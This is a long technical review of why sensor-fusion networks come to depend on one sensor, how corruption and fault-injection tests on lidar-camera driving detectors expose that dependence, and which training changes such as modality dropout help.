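Peng and colleagues trained a network on the images and sound of VGGSound, a collection of videos sorted into 309 kinds of sound event. The network beat networks that used either channel alone, but its encoders were undertrained. When the researchers froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its features, both encoders did worse than ones trained on a single channel, and the image encoder fell further short. A fused detector that outperforms every single-sensor detector may therefore still contain a weak encoder.

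### Why one channel gets ahead

Shrinking gradients explain why a channel that has fallen behind stays behind, but not why it fell behind in the first place.

In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that adding sound to a network that classified videos from pictures alone lowered its accuracy from 72.6% to 71.4%. The videos came from Kinetics, a dataset covering 400 human actions. The combined network could have matched the simpler one by giving sound a weight of zero, but training did not find that solution. Each of the four possible combinations of pictures, sound and optical flow (a record of how pixels move between frames) did worse than a network using only the best channel in that combination.

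The combined network made fewer errors on its training videos and more on new ones, so it was overfitting, which means learning patterns peculiar to the training set. Wang and colleagues measure overfitting between two points in training with the ratio

growth in the gap between validation and training loss ÷ fall in validation loss

where the validation loss comes from examples kept out of training. Suppose a camera network's training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.4 and its validation loss from 2.2 to 1.9. The gap has grown by 0.3 and the validation loss has fallen by 0.3, so the ratio is 1. If a microphone network's training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 but its validation loss only from 2.4 to 2.3, the ratio is 9. Joint training has to stop both encoders at the same time, which will be too late for the microphone or too early for the camera.

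This account assumes that channels overfit at different rates, and the team's training curves show that sound did overfit more than pictures. It explains why adding a channel can lower accuracy, but it doesn't imply that the network ignores a channel. Some of the lost accuracy may even come from relying too much on the channel the network has memorised.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a jointly trained network comes to rely on the channel it can learn from fastest, and then stops learning to use the others. They call this the greedy learner hypothesis. It assumes that every channel carries some information about the answer, but that channels differ in how much they carry and how fast networks learn from them. The team tested the hypothesis on networks with two connected branches, each with its own input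 and its own loss. A branch can lower its loss by improving its own features or by using those it receives from the other branch.

In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues gave both branches of a network the same input, such as the same view of a 3D object. Many of the trained networks still relied mostly on one branch, but neither branch was favoured more often over repeated runs. When the two inputs differed, the networks relied more on one of them on average. So a network can come to rely on one channel even if neither is better, but differences between the channels affect which one it relies on. Measured learning speed followed the same pattern. This supports the hypothesis that learning speed affects reliance, although both could depend on something else, such as how much information each channel carries.

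Wu and colleagues also found that increasing the penalty on large weights, a common treatment for overfitting, made networks rely more unevenly on their inputs. Someone who followed only Wang's account might therefore apply this penalty and make the imbalance worse.

### A proof in a simple setting

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved, for a simple mathematical model, that joint training can neglect a channel. The model has K classes and two channels. In each channel, every class has its own feature, a fixed direction in the data. Most readings show the correct feature strongly, but a small share μ are "insufficient", with a feature so faint that other features obscure it. Each channel has a single-layer encoder, and the network adds the two encoders' outputs to get its scores. All weights start as small random numbers.

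For each class, chance makes one encoder's starting weights match its feature slightly better. If Γ is the strength of the match, each early training step increases it by roughly

ηAΓ^(q−1)

where η is the step size, A is a constant of moderate size and q is at least 3. With q = 3, growth depends on the square of Γ. Say the lidar starts at 0.011 and the camera at 0.010, with the same A. By the time the lidar reaches 1, the camera has only reached about 0.1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. (If growth were proportional to Γ itself, the lead would stay at 10%.) The lidar now accounts for the training labels in that class, the shared error shrinks, and the camera never catches up.

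The theorem applies when K is large enough. The trained network then almost certainly makes no errors on its training data, but either channel can lose. The losing encoder, tested alone, gets at least 1/K of new examples wrong, which is like failing on one whole class. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two channels' chances of winning, which add up to nearly 1. The combined network's error rate on new examples is then about

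p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

Suppose lidar readings are insufficient 2% of the time and camera images 10%, and the network has a 70% chance of learning to rely on the lidar and a 30% chance of learning to rely on the camera. Its error rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4% on average, while a lidar-only network would have an error rate of 2%. A network that made full use of both sensors would fail only when both were insufficient, which would be 0.2% of the time if those failures were independent.

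Real perception networks differ greatly from this setting. Their encoders have many layers and often start from weights trained on other data, and they must locate objects with 3D boxes as well as classify them. A car's detector may distinguish only ten or so classes, whereas the theorem requires a large K. The steep early growth also depends on a smoothed activation function that curves near zero, while the standard one is a straight line above zero. Huang and colleagues argue that the two behave similarly.

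The same pattern also appeared in a more realistic network that classified items from pictures and text. After joint training, its picture encoder scored zero on some classes, such as "fabric", that a pictures-only network could partly recognise.

Pretraining should change the outcome, since the proof depends on random starting weights. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) extends the theory to encoders that first train alone, and concludes that a suitable starting state can prevent the competition. But in *SiMO* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a combined network that started from pretrained encoders did worse than lidar alone. The study used simulated cars that pool their sensor data to detect other vehicles. It scored detectors by average precision, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. The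 lidar-only detector scored 87.2, the camera-only detector 25.3, and the combined network 78.5.

When the team froze the encoders during joint training, the score rose to 85.1, so much of the loss seems to come from how joint training changed the encoders. With the required overlap lowered to 30%, the combined network scored 96.1 against 96.7 for lidar alone, so it could still find the vehicles, and its lower score under the stricter requirement came mostly from placing boxes less precisely. Wen and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that lidar dominates because it provides 3D positions directly, while a camera encoder has to infer them.

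*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the reliance on one sensor to the layers that merge the channels. Single neurons there can respond to features from several channels, which entangles one channel's noise with another's useful features. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, such as dropping a channel. If this is right, good encoders alone won't solve the problem.

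### Measuring how much each channel adds

The conditional utilisation rate measures how much of a network's accuracy depends on one channel when the other is already available. Wu and colleagues introduced it for their branched networks, where they cut the exchange between branches by replacing the shared features with averages. In a network that recognised hand gestures from depth and colour video, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so the network hardly used colour. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, use a simpler version:

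rate for a channel = (accuracy with both − accuracy with only the other) ÷ accuracy with both

Suppose a network's accuracy is 80% with both channels, 78% with lidar alone and 30% with the camera alone. The camera's rate is (80 − 78) ÷ 80 = 0.025, and the lidar's is (80 − 30) ÷ 80 = 0.625.

"Camera alone" here means the camera encoder from the combined network. A useful comparison is a separate network trained only on camera images. If the separate network reached 65%, joint training would have left the camera encoder undertrained. If it also reached 30%, the images themselves would probably be the limit, and relying on the lidar would be reasonable.

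The rate does not count information that both channels share. Another network might reach 78% accuracy with either channel alone and 80% with both. Its camera would also have a rate of 0.025 but, unlike the first network's camera, could almost replace the lidar. A low rate can therefore mean either a neglected sensor or a good backup, and an engineer needs the single-channel accuracies to tell which.

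Averaging also hides rare cases. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test scenes contain a black tyre on the road that the lidar misses and the camera detects. Without the camera, accuracy would fall from 80% to 79.8%, so these scenes add only 0.0025 to the camera's rate. On those 20 scenes alone, the rate would be 1.

### Shortcuts

Networks with a single sensor can also learn to rely on the first cue that works. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They describe networks that recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on cows in unusual places such as beaches. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

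The cause resembles the one in joint training. Geirhos and colleagues note that training with cross-entropy tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They compare this with the blocking effect in animals, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a new, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

Modality dominance can be a shortcut, where a network relies on an easy cue in one channel instead of a more dependable cue in another. Wu and colleagues created such a case with handwritten digits. Their network received two pictures of each digit, one grey and one in a single colour. The colour was a strong clue to the digit in training but a weak one in later tests. A network given only the grey pictures got 99% right, while the network given both got 45%. Part of the drop came from the network's design,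 which averaged the predictions of both branches and so included the coloured branch's mistakes. But accuracy rose to 91% when the team trained the same design to learn more evenly from both pictures.

A second sensor doesn't help if the same shortcut appears in both channels. In the kitchen, the trivet under a hot pan is red in the colour image and warm in the heat image. A robot could have a high utilisation rate for each camera and still miss a hot steel pan on a bare worktop because it had learned to detect the trivet. An ordinary test would not reveal this if its hot pans were all on trivets too. More training data of the same kind would not help either, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets contain shortcuts.

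### Why rare hazards make it worse

Relying on one sensor adds little to the training loss if that sensor rarely fails. Suppose 50 of 100,000 training scenes contain a hazard that only the camera records, and the network relies on a different sensor. It assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 in ordinary scenes, for a loss of about 0.105 each, and 0.1 in the 50 rare ones, for a loss of about 2.3 each. The average loss is 0.1065. If the network handled the rare scenes as well as the ordinary ones, the average would be 0.1054, only 1% lower. Raising the probability in ordinary scenes from 0.90 to 0.91 would reduce the average loss by about ten times as much.

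The rare scenes also appear in few of the updates to the network's weights, only about one in 63 if each update uses 32 scenes. Late in training, when the ordinary scenes have very low losses, the rare ones account for more of the total loss, and a large network may well fit all 50. But with so few examples, it could memorise those scenes without learning what such hazards generally look like to a camera.

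Standard checks are unlikely to catch this. A validation set of 10,000 similar scenes would contain about five of the rare hazards, so they would barely affect the choice of an engineer who picks the version with the best overall score. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a network can get a high average score by being approximately right about the common cases. They also mention networks that do well on a majority group but make many errors on smaller ones.

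### Is equal reliance the right goal?

*PDMP* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view, held by many of these researchers, that unequal reliance is a fault to correct. Its experiments varied how strongly sound and pictures influenced training. On CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions, equal influence worked better than ordinary joint training, but the best results came when sound had about 0.71 times the influence of pictures. On AVE, another set of videos with sound, equal influence made the results worse.

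They explain the difference by distinguishing the channel a network learns from fastest from the channel that is most accurate alone. On CREMA-D, their networks learned faster from sound but were more accurate with pictures, so holding back sound helped. On AVE, their networks both learned faster from sound and were more accurate with it, so holding it back did harm. But which channel is more accurate can depend on the set-up. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout also trained single-channel networks on CREMA-D, and theirs did slightly better with sound (61.9%) than with video (60.7%).

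Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, regard imbalance as a problem but argue that current remedies don't solve it. On two sets of clips of people expressing opinions, none of the four balancing methods they tested was reliably better than plain joint training. With text and video from one of the sets, plain training got 74.4% right, and the methods and their variants got between 73.5% and 75.5%. With sound and video from the same set, they all did worse than plain training. Kaffeza and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly use how quickly a channel fits the training data as a measure of how much it helps on new data. Their networks were small and used precomputed features, so large perception networks might behave differently.

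Both papers evaluate networks mainly by average accuracy with every channel working. By that standard, a car that relies on its lidar to detect nearly all pedestrians may be well trained. Safety also depends on how the car performs when the lidar fails, and the camera encoder then has to work well even in scenes where it normally adds nothing.

### Models that also use language

Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks that answered questions about images relied on patterns in the wording of the questions and ignored the images. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, such a network can answer a question about a banana's colour without using the image.

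*Tri-PvP* (2026) tests newer language models that also take in images and sound by giving them evidence that conflicts between channels. A simple classifier could detect a bias towards one channel in a model's internal activity, generally from the early layers on. It detected bias towards images most easily and bias towards sound least easily. In Gemma4 the signal grew stronger up to the middle and later layers, while in Qwen2.5 it was almost at full strength after the first few. The preference therefore forms well before the model produces its answer, but these measurements don't explain how training created it.

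Some of these preferences may not be fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *When Modalities Conflict* that the channel a model follows depends on how uncertain it is about each one. A model that usually follows the text may do so because the text is usually clearer. People also give more weight to the more precise cue. In both cases, a precise cue can still mislead. For example, a sharp photograph of a hot steel pan could make a model confident that the pan is cold.

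It is uncertain how far these accounts apply to vision-language-action models. Many such models start from networks pretrained on huge numbers of colour images, and engineers add any encoder for heat or depth later. The proof by Huang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, but its reasoning suggests that colour would have a large early advantage. Thermo-VLA's 18-point gain from a better way of merging heat with colour fits that explanation, but the simpler model may have used the heat image badly rather than ignored it.

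## How is dependence on one sensor tested, and what have the tests found?

Engineers test for this dependence with corruption tests, in which they remove or degrade one sensor's data and measure how much worse a trained detector performs. These tests run on recorded drives, without damaging a real sensor, and require no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Most published tests use the cameras and lidar of road vehicles.

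### One test from start to finish

A typical test uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The cars that recorded it carried six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. People drew a 3D box around every vehicle, pedestrian and other object that a detector should find.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested several detectors on these scenes, including BEVFusion, a popular design that turns camera images and lidar points into two overhead maps of the surroundings and merges them. BEVFusion scored 66.9 out of 100 with both sensors working. When the researchers replaced the lidar data with an empty point cloud and left the images and the correct answers unchanged, it scored 0.0. With the lidar restored and all six cameras blank, it scored 56.2.

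The score is mean average precision (mAP). A detector assigns a confidence to each object it reports, and lowering the confidence threshold finds more real objects but lets in more false reports. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, with zero for levels the detector never reaches. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians with no false reports, and never finds the rest, therefore scores about 60 for pedestrians. mAP is the mean of these scores over all object classes, of which nuScenes has ten.

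Part of the fall from 66.9 to zero is unavoidable, so the result has to be compared with that of a detector built for the remaining sensor alone. Zhang and colleagues' camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same scenes. About half of the loss was therefore unavoidable, at least for a detector of that kind, while the fused detector could have avoided the rest by making better use of the camera images.

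Here, the utilisation rate described in the previous section is 1 for the lidar and 0.16 for the cameras. A rate as low as 0.16 can mean that a sensor is a good backup, but these cameras are not, because the system scored zero without lidar.

### What happens when the lidar fails

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for these tests in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*. They listed faults that occur in real vehicles, such as a damaged sensor, mud on a lens, a loose mounting or an overloaded cable, and wrote software that simulates them on any recorded drive. Such faults are rare, but they applied each one to the whole dataset, so the scores measure how well a detector performs during a fault rather than in everyday driving.

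The table gives mAP on nuScenes for three fused detectors. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, serves as a control.

| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar only) | PointAugmenting | MVX-Net | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 56.8 | 46.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 |
| No lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lidar covers only the front 120° | 15.6 | 13.3 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Half of objects return no lidar points | 28.4 | 21.3 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
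| Lidar frozen in half of frames | 26.1 | 25.3 | 35.2 | 33.4 |
| Only the front camera working | – | 31.6 | 17.5 | 64.4 |
| Mud on lenses | – | 40.7 | 45.5 | 65.5 |
| Cameras frozen in half of frames | – | 42.1 | 48.3 | 65.9 |
| Cameras up to 5° out of alignment | – | 43.6 | 50.8 | 66.5 |

Without lidar, none of the fused detectors found any object, although all six cameras were working. A camera-only detector in the same study scored 34.9.

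Part of the reason is that earlier fused detectors used lidar points, or objects proposed from them, to look up the matching parts of the image, so without points they had nothing to look up, as Liang, Xie and colleagues explain in *BEVFusion* (2022). Liang's team gave the cameras their own path to the map seen from above, and that path scored between 22.7 and 27.1 when trained alone. (The BEVFusion in the opening example is a different design, published by another group the same year.) But when Zhang and colleagues trained Liang's design in the ordinary way and removed the lidar, its score still fell from 68.1 to 0.0. A separate path lets the cameras work alone only if the layers after the merge also learn to use camera input without lidar.

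Losing part of the lidar's view gave a similar result. With the view cut to 120°, a third of the full circle, TransFusion kept 30% of its score and the lidar-only detector kept 27%. TransFusion's cameras still covered the whole circle, but they did little to help it detect objects outside the lidar's view.

The test that removes lidar returns from single objects is the closest to a real hazard. On a rainy day, a commercial automated car's lidar recorded almost no points from a black car, while a white car beside it looked normal. Yu, Tang and colleagues imitated this by giving each object a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, would be expected to lose about half its score, and it lost exactly half. Detectors that combine lidar and cameras lost between 44% and 55%, so their cameras barely helped them detect the affected objects, even though those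 objects were still visible in the images.

Timing errors matter more for lidar than for cameras in these detectors. The researchers froze one sensor's data so that the detector kept receiving an old frame, and the score fell in proportion to the share of frozen frames. Freezing the lidar data half the time halved TransFusion's score, while freezing the camera data lowered it by one point.

The last four rows of the table make TransFusion look more robust than it is. It kept 98% of its score in the camera tests because it hardly used the cameras. Over all the tests, it kept 79%, the best average of the three, even though it kept only 40% in the lidar tests, slightly less than the other two. A detector that ignored its cameras completely would pass every camera test, so a detector can get a high average over many corruptions because of the dependence that the tests are supposed to expose.

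Yu, Tang and colleagues found, to their surprise, that mud on the lens generally did more harm than a missing camera. They suggest that networks work better with a black image than with a partly covered one. The comparison may not be fair, because they removed one camera at a time but seem to have put mud on all of them. When they instead removed every camera except the front one, MVX-Net scored 17.5, far below its 45.5 with mud.

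### Simulated weather

Weather usually weakens a signal without removing it, and often affects both sensors. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced nuScenes-C, a benchmark with 27 corruptions at five severities, covering weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to objects and misalignment. Motion corruptions degraded performance most in the detectors tested. Fused detectors were more robust than the others, and camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images.

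This is consistent with the zeros in the earlier table. Yu, Tang and colleagues found that a fused detector can perform better than a single-sensor one when the signals are weak and still fail completely when it loses its main sensor.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied ten corruptions at three severities to five sensor-fusion detectors. The simulated fog cut visibility to 300, 150 and 50 metres, and the beam test left 16, 8 and 4 of the lidar's 32 beams. On average, the detectors kept 80% to 87% of their score. They kept 93% to 99% in simulated darkness, 58% to 81% in fog and 63% to 79% with fewer lidar beams.

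These percentages would be lower with mAP. The team used the nuScenes detection score (NDS), half of which comes from mAP and half from how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds, including their position, size and speed. A detector can miss most objects and still score well on the second half. When Yu, Tang and colleagues narrowed the lidar's view to 120°, CenterPoint kept 66% of its NDS but only 27% of its mAP.

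Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to how each one combines sensor data. DeepInteraction, the least robust on average, mixes the two channels early and gives them equal importance, so noise in either one spreads. TransFusion finds its candidate objects from lidar alone, and its performance fell sharply when the lidar lost beams. CMT, the most robust, was trained on examples that included missing sensors. These explanations are plausible, but the five detectors differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which differences affected robustness.

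SparseFusion came second in MultiCorrupt, which the team attributes to the model's separate branches for camera and lidar. But when Zhang and colleagues later removed the lidar data entirely, SparseFusion scored 0.0. This failure could not have shown up in MultiCorrupt, because even its hardest lidar tests leave some points in the data.

In some of Zhang and colleagues' weather tests, adding a second sensor made detection worse. In the second-heaviest of five levels of simulated snow, lidar-only CenterPoint scored 11.9, while seven fused detectors scored between 6.4 and 7.6. In clear conditions, the fused detectors had scored at least ten points higher than CenterPoint. The snow degraded both the images and the point clouds, and CenterPoint was the only detector of the eight that didn't use images. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same pattern in software that labels every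 lidar point with the object it belongs to, where using a corrupted sensor alongside a sound one can be worse than using the sound one alone. It also reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower leading systems' scores by 5 to 16 points.

In the darkest simulated night scenes, a camera-only detector's score fell from 34.3 to 2.0, while detectors that combined the camera with a second sensor still scored 60 or more.

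Simulated weather leaves out many of the effects of real weather. MultiCorrupt uses a physical model of how fog affects laser light and adds fog of the same density to the images. Zhang and colleagues weaken the lidar returns and delete points, removing more at greater distances. Both methods alter recordings of drives that took place without fog, so the data don't include droplets on the lens or other drivers slowing down and switching on their fog lamps.

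Recordings made in real fog and snow show different streets and traffic from those made in clear weather, so a detector's lower score on them might only mean that the scenes were harder. Simulation avoids this problem by keeping the scene fixed and changing one thing at a time. It is therefore useful for comparing two detectors, although it is a poor way to predict how either will perform on a foggy motorway.

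The severity levels aren't standard either. The heaviest snow that Dong and colleagues simulate for lidar has a snowfall rate of 7.29, while MultiCorrupt's levels range from 5 to 70 millimetres an hour. If both use the same units, the heaviest snow in Dong and colleagues' benchmark is close to the lightest in MultiCorrupt.

### When the camera is the main sensor

Some networks depend on a sensor other than lidar. In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models that map lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges as the car drives. Much of this is flat paint, which shows clearly on camera but is hard to distinguish from asphalt with lidar.

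The team tested two models that combine the sensors. Without cameras, HIMap lost 68.9 points of mAP from a normal score of 74.3, which leaves about 5. Without lidar, it lost 41.5. The other model, MapTR, started at 62.5 and lost about the same either way, 40.0 points without cameras and 42.1 without lidar. (The lidar test left a single point in the data, since the models can't run with none.)

A lidar-only version of HIMap scored 64.3, while the fused version scored about 5 when it had only lidar. The comparison isn't exact, because the lidar-only version combined several scans, which raises the score, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The fused HIMap could hardly build a road map from lidar, even though lidar can support a good one.

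HIMap was also more accurate than MapTR, the other fused model, without sensor faults, but it was less robust to them. Across the 13 combinations of camera and lidar faults, HIMap kept an average of 42% of its fault-free score, while MapTR kept 57%.

The effect of a fault also depends on the task. Missing lidar returns from dark objects hardly affected these models, because those objects are mostly vehicles, which the map doesn't include. The same kind of fault had halved the scores of Yu and Tang's object detectors.

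### Results from 2026

Standard fused detectors still fail without lidar. Zhang and colleagues compared seven that normally score between 66.8 and 70.9, and all seven scored 0.0 or 0.1 without it. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), Essl, Moscati and colleagues independently tested BEVFusion, which scored 1.1 with cameras alone and 56.4 with lidar alone, very close to Zhang's figures. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) calls this pattern "geometric collapse" and says it appears consistently in benchmarks.

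Detectors designed or trained to work without one of their sensors do much better, and most of those in Zhang's comparison scored between 33 and 41 without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a detector that kept 67% of its mAP without lidar and 85% without cameras. A detector that combines sensors therefore does not have to fail completely when it loses one.

However, a design that copes much better with losing a sensor completely may do only slightly better when a sensor is degraded. With only camera input, the two robust designs that Essl and colleagues tested scored 20.0 and 35.0, against BEVFusion's 1.1. When the team applied five of MultiCorrupt's corruptions, including fog, blur and misalignment, the robust designs kept 77% of their NDS on average and BEVFusion kept 75%.

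Complete loss of a sensor is unusually easy to prepare for because blank input always looks the same, so engineers can train a detector on exactly the input they will later test it with. *SARFusion* (2026) criticises much of the work on robust fusion for concentrating on predefined corruptions and whole-sensor failures. A real sensor is more likely to be half covered, slightly loose or a fraction of a second late, in a combination that no benchmark contains. Hao and colleagues concede that their 29 corruptions can't cover everything that happens on the road.

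### What average precision leaves out

mAP does not measure danger, and even a perfect simulation of fog would not change that. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead of the car counts as much as one on the pavement 40 metres behind it. Suppose a test contains 5,000 pedestrians, 50 of them in the car's path. A detector that misses all 50 loses about 1 point of average precision for pedestrians. Averaged over ten classes, that is 0.1 points of mAP, less than the differences researchers routinely report between detectors.

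mAP also treats each frame separately. One detector might fail to report each pedestrian in a random tenth of the frames, while another always misses the same tenth of the pedestrians. They could have the same mAP. The first would be nearly harmless in a car that processes ten frames a second, because the next frame usually corrects the mistake. The second would never detect some of the people in front of it.

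Mean average precision (mAP) summarises a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds, but a car on the road uses one threshold at a time. A corruption could lower the confidence of every detection, correct or false, by the same amount without changing mAP, because their ranking would stay the same. If many correct detections fell below the car's threshold, the car would miss those objects.

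Some tests are even narrower. KITTI-C, a sister benchmark of nuScenes-C built on an older German dataset, is still in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports its KITTI-C results as average precision for cars rated moderately difficult to detect, which does not measure missed pedestrians.

### Faults in a complete driving system

Some researchers therefore inject sensor faults into complete driving software and record what the car does. Tian, Ding and colleagues tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator (*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). Apollo runs separate networks on the camera images and the lidar points and then combines their results.

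The team modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults and tested each in 100 traffic scenarios. They ran every scenario with and without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if the car drove safely without the fault. For some of the faults, the table shows the number of scenarios with a violation, averaged over ten repeats.

| Camera fault | Scenarios out of 100 | Lidar fault | Scenarios out of 100 |
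|---|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from a faulty circuit | 51.0 |
| Camera knocked out of line | 0.6 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Interference from strong light | 65.7 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Sensor shifted | 90.6 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Sensor tilted | 95.0 |

Apollo tolerated most minor camera faults but almost no lidar faults. Running separate networks was not enough to protect it. Tian and colleagues explain that the car relies on lidar to locate obstacles and uses the camera mainly to help identify them.

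Lidar could not replace the camera for every task. A colour-balance fault in the camera caused violations in about 9 scenarios, all involving traffic lights. Apollo misclassified green lights as red and stopped when the image had a reddish tint, and it misclassified yellow lights as green and drove on when the tint was yellowish.

These numbers indicate in how many scenarios a bad enough version of a fault can cause a violation, not how likely the fault is to cause a crash. For each scenario, the team searched for harmful fault settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most harmful ones. Random settings produced significantly fewer violations. The numbers also depend on how researchers model the fault. When the team took its model of misalignment from an earlier benchmark, violations occurred in about 53 scenarios instead of 96.

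The definition of a violation includes collisions and running red lights, but also blocking other traffic or failing to reach the destination. A car that detected the fault and stopped at the roadside would fail the test, although stopping may be the safest thing it could do.

Tian and colleagues didn't count missed objects, so their results don't show what share of perception errors became driving errors. They do suggest that many didn't. Fog modelled on the earlier benchmark caused a violation in 0.3 scenarios out of 100, whereas MultiCorrupt's fog lowered its detectors' scores by between 19% and 42%. Apollo's different networks and possibly thinner fog may explain some of the difference. A car can also drive safely past many objects that it fails to detect, although in some situations missing one is enough to cause a crash.

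The team tried to reproduce some of the simulator's failures with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of people. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or tilted the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. About 60% of the selected camera failures and 80% of the lidar failures happened again, as did 92% of those with the torch. This suggests that many failures found in the simulator can happen on a real car, but it doesn't show whether the simulator missed others, because the team only tested cases that had already failed there.

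The torch causes a common-cause failure, since its light overexposes the camera and overwhelms the lidar at the same time. Tian and colleagues found that such light caused far more violations when it affected both sensors, because neither sensor could make up for the data missing from the other.

In a smaller study, *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, Matos (2025) injected faults into different software, the open-source driving system Autoware, and found a similar dependence on lidar. Silencing the lidar or adding severe noise to its data led to erratic driving and collisions. So did faults in the gyroscope, which measures how the car is turning. The system tolerated faults in its other sensors better.

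### Wrong readings that look right

The two most harmful lidar faults in Apollo were tilting and shifting the sensor. A tilted lidar still produces a full point cloud, but with everything in the wrong place. Losing beams visibly thins the cloud and did less harm. The severities of these faults aren't directly comparable, and a car may also use its lidar to locate itself, which would add to the effect of a tilt. Still, wrong readings plausibly do more damage than missing ones, because software can detect an empty point cloud by counting points, while a complete cloud has no obvious sign that its positions are wrong.

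Other tests use deliberate interference, in which an attacker chooses the wrong reading. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors through the camera alone, using computed patterns in the scene, and left the lidar data untouched. They misled all six fused detectors they tried, as well as a camera-only one. In one kind of attack, mAP fell from 82.4 to 35.3. In another, the detector's confidence in a chosen object fell from 0.73 to 0.16, low enough for many systems to discard the detection.

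The size of the drop in Cheng's attack is surprising, since standard fused detectors lose little when their cameras go blank. BEVFusion lost 11 points in Zhang's blackout test, while Cheng's attack lowered another detector's score by 47 points. The detectors and scenes differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the reason for the contrast is fairly clear. A blackout test measures how much a detector normally gains from its cameras, while an attack looks for the image that changes the result most. Cameras can therefore contribute little on ordinary roads and still be able to override correct lidar data.

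An obvious defence is to compare the sensors and raise an alarm when they disagree. If the lidar detects a solid object where the camera network finds no obstacle, the car can slow down. But sensors often disagree even when nobody is attacking them, for example over glass, black cars and reflections. A strict check would therefore cause a lot of false braking, and loosening it could let attacks through.

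The comparison also fails if both networks make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work in which Cao and colleagues (2021) altered the shapes of 3D objects so that a driving system using both camera and lidar failed to detect them and crashed. These objects reflect light and laser pulses much like any others, so the readings contain evidence of them, but the networks have learned features that the altered shapes don't trigger. Better training could therefore help, unlike in the case of the hot steel pan, whose image contains no evidence of heat.

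The usual defense is to train the detector on manipulated examples. This works best against attacks that resemble those examples, and an attacker who knows about the training can search for a different shape or pattern. Adding radar would provide a signal that the altered object was not designed to deceive. Radar may well detect the object, but this helps only if the car's software gives radar enough weight to override two other sensors that agree.

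## Which training and design changes keep the other sensors useful?

A detector that scores zero without lidar may still be receiving six good camera images. Engineers have tried to make networks use those images by hiding sensors during training, adding a path that needs only one sensor, and changing how fast each channel learns or how much weight it gets. A robot that lacks the right sensor needs a new one, and researchers have tried two very different ways of adding it to an already trained robot.

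### Hiding sensors during training

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which randomly blanks one sensor's input during training so that the network has to learn to use the other. Zhang and colleagues use a common mix, taken from the detector CMT, with both sensors in 50% of the training examples, the cameras alone in 25% and the lidar alone in 25%.

This helps the camera encoder because the network can't get the answer from a blank lidar. In the earlier example of a network learning to detect pedestrians, the error reaching the camera encoder fell from 0.5 to 0.007 once the network could detect them with lidar. When the lidar is blank, that error returns to about 0.5. Averaged over training examples with and without lidar, it is about 0.13, roughly 18 times as much as without dropout.

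Dropout also trains the layers after the merge, because a quarter of the examples reach them with camera features and no lidar features.

The training examples have to include every sensor failure that the detector should handle. Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of failures when training their own design, Grace-BEV, always keeping both sensors in half of the examples. When no examples lacked lidar, the detector scored only 5.2 mAP in a test without lidar. Removing lidar from 10% of examples raised that score to 22.1, and removing it from 25% raised it to 32.8. When the team removed only lidar, the score without cameras fell from 63.6 to 34.8. The mix hardly affected the score with both sensors working.

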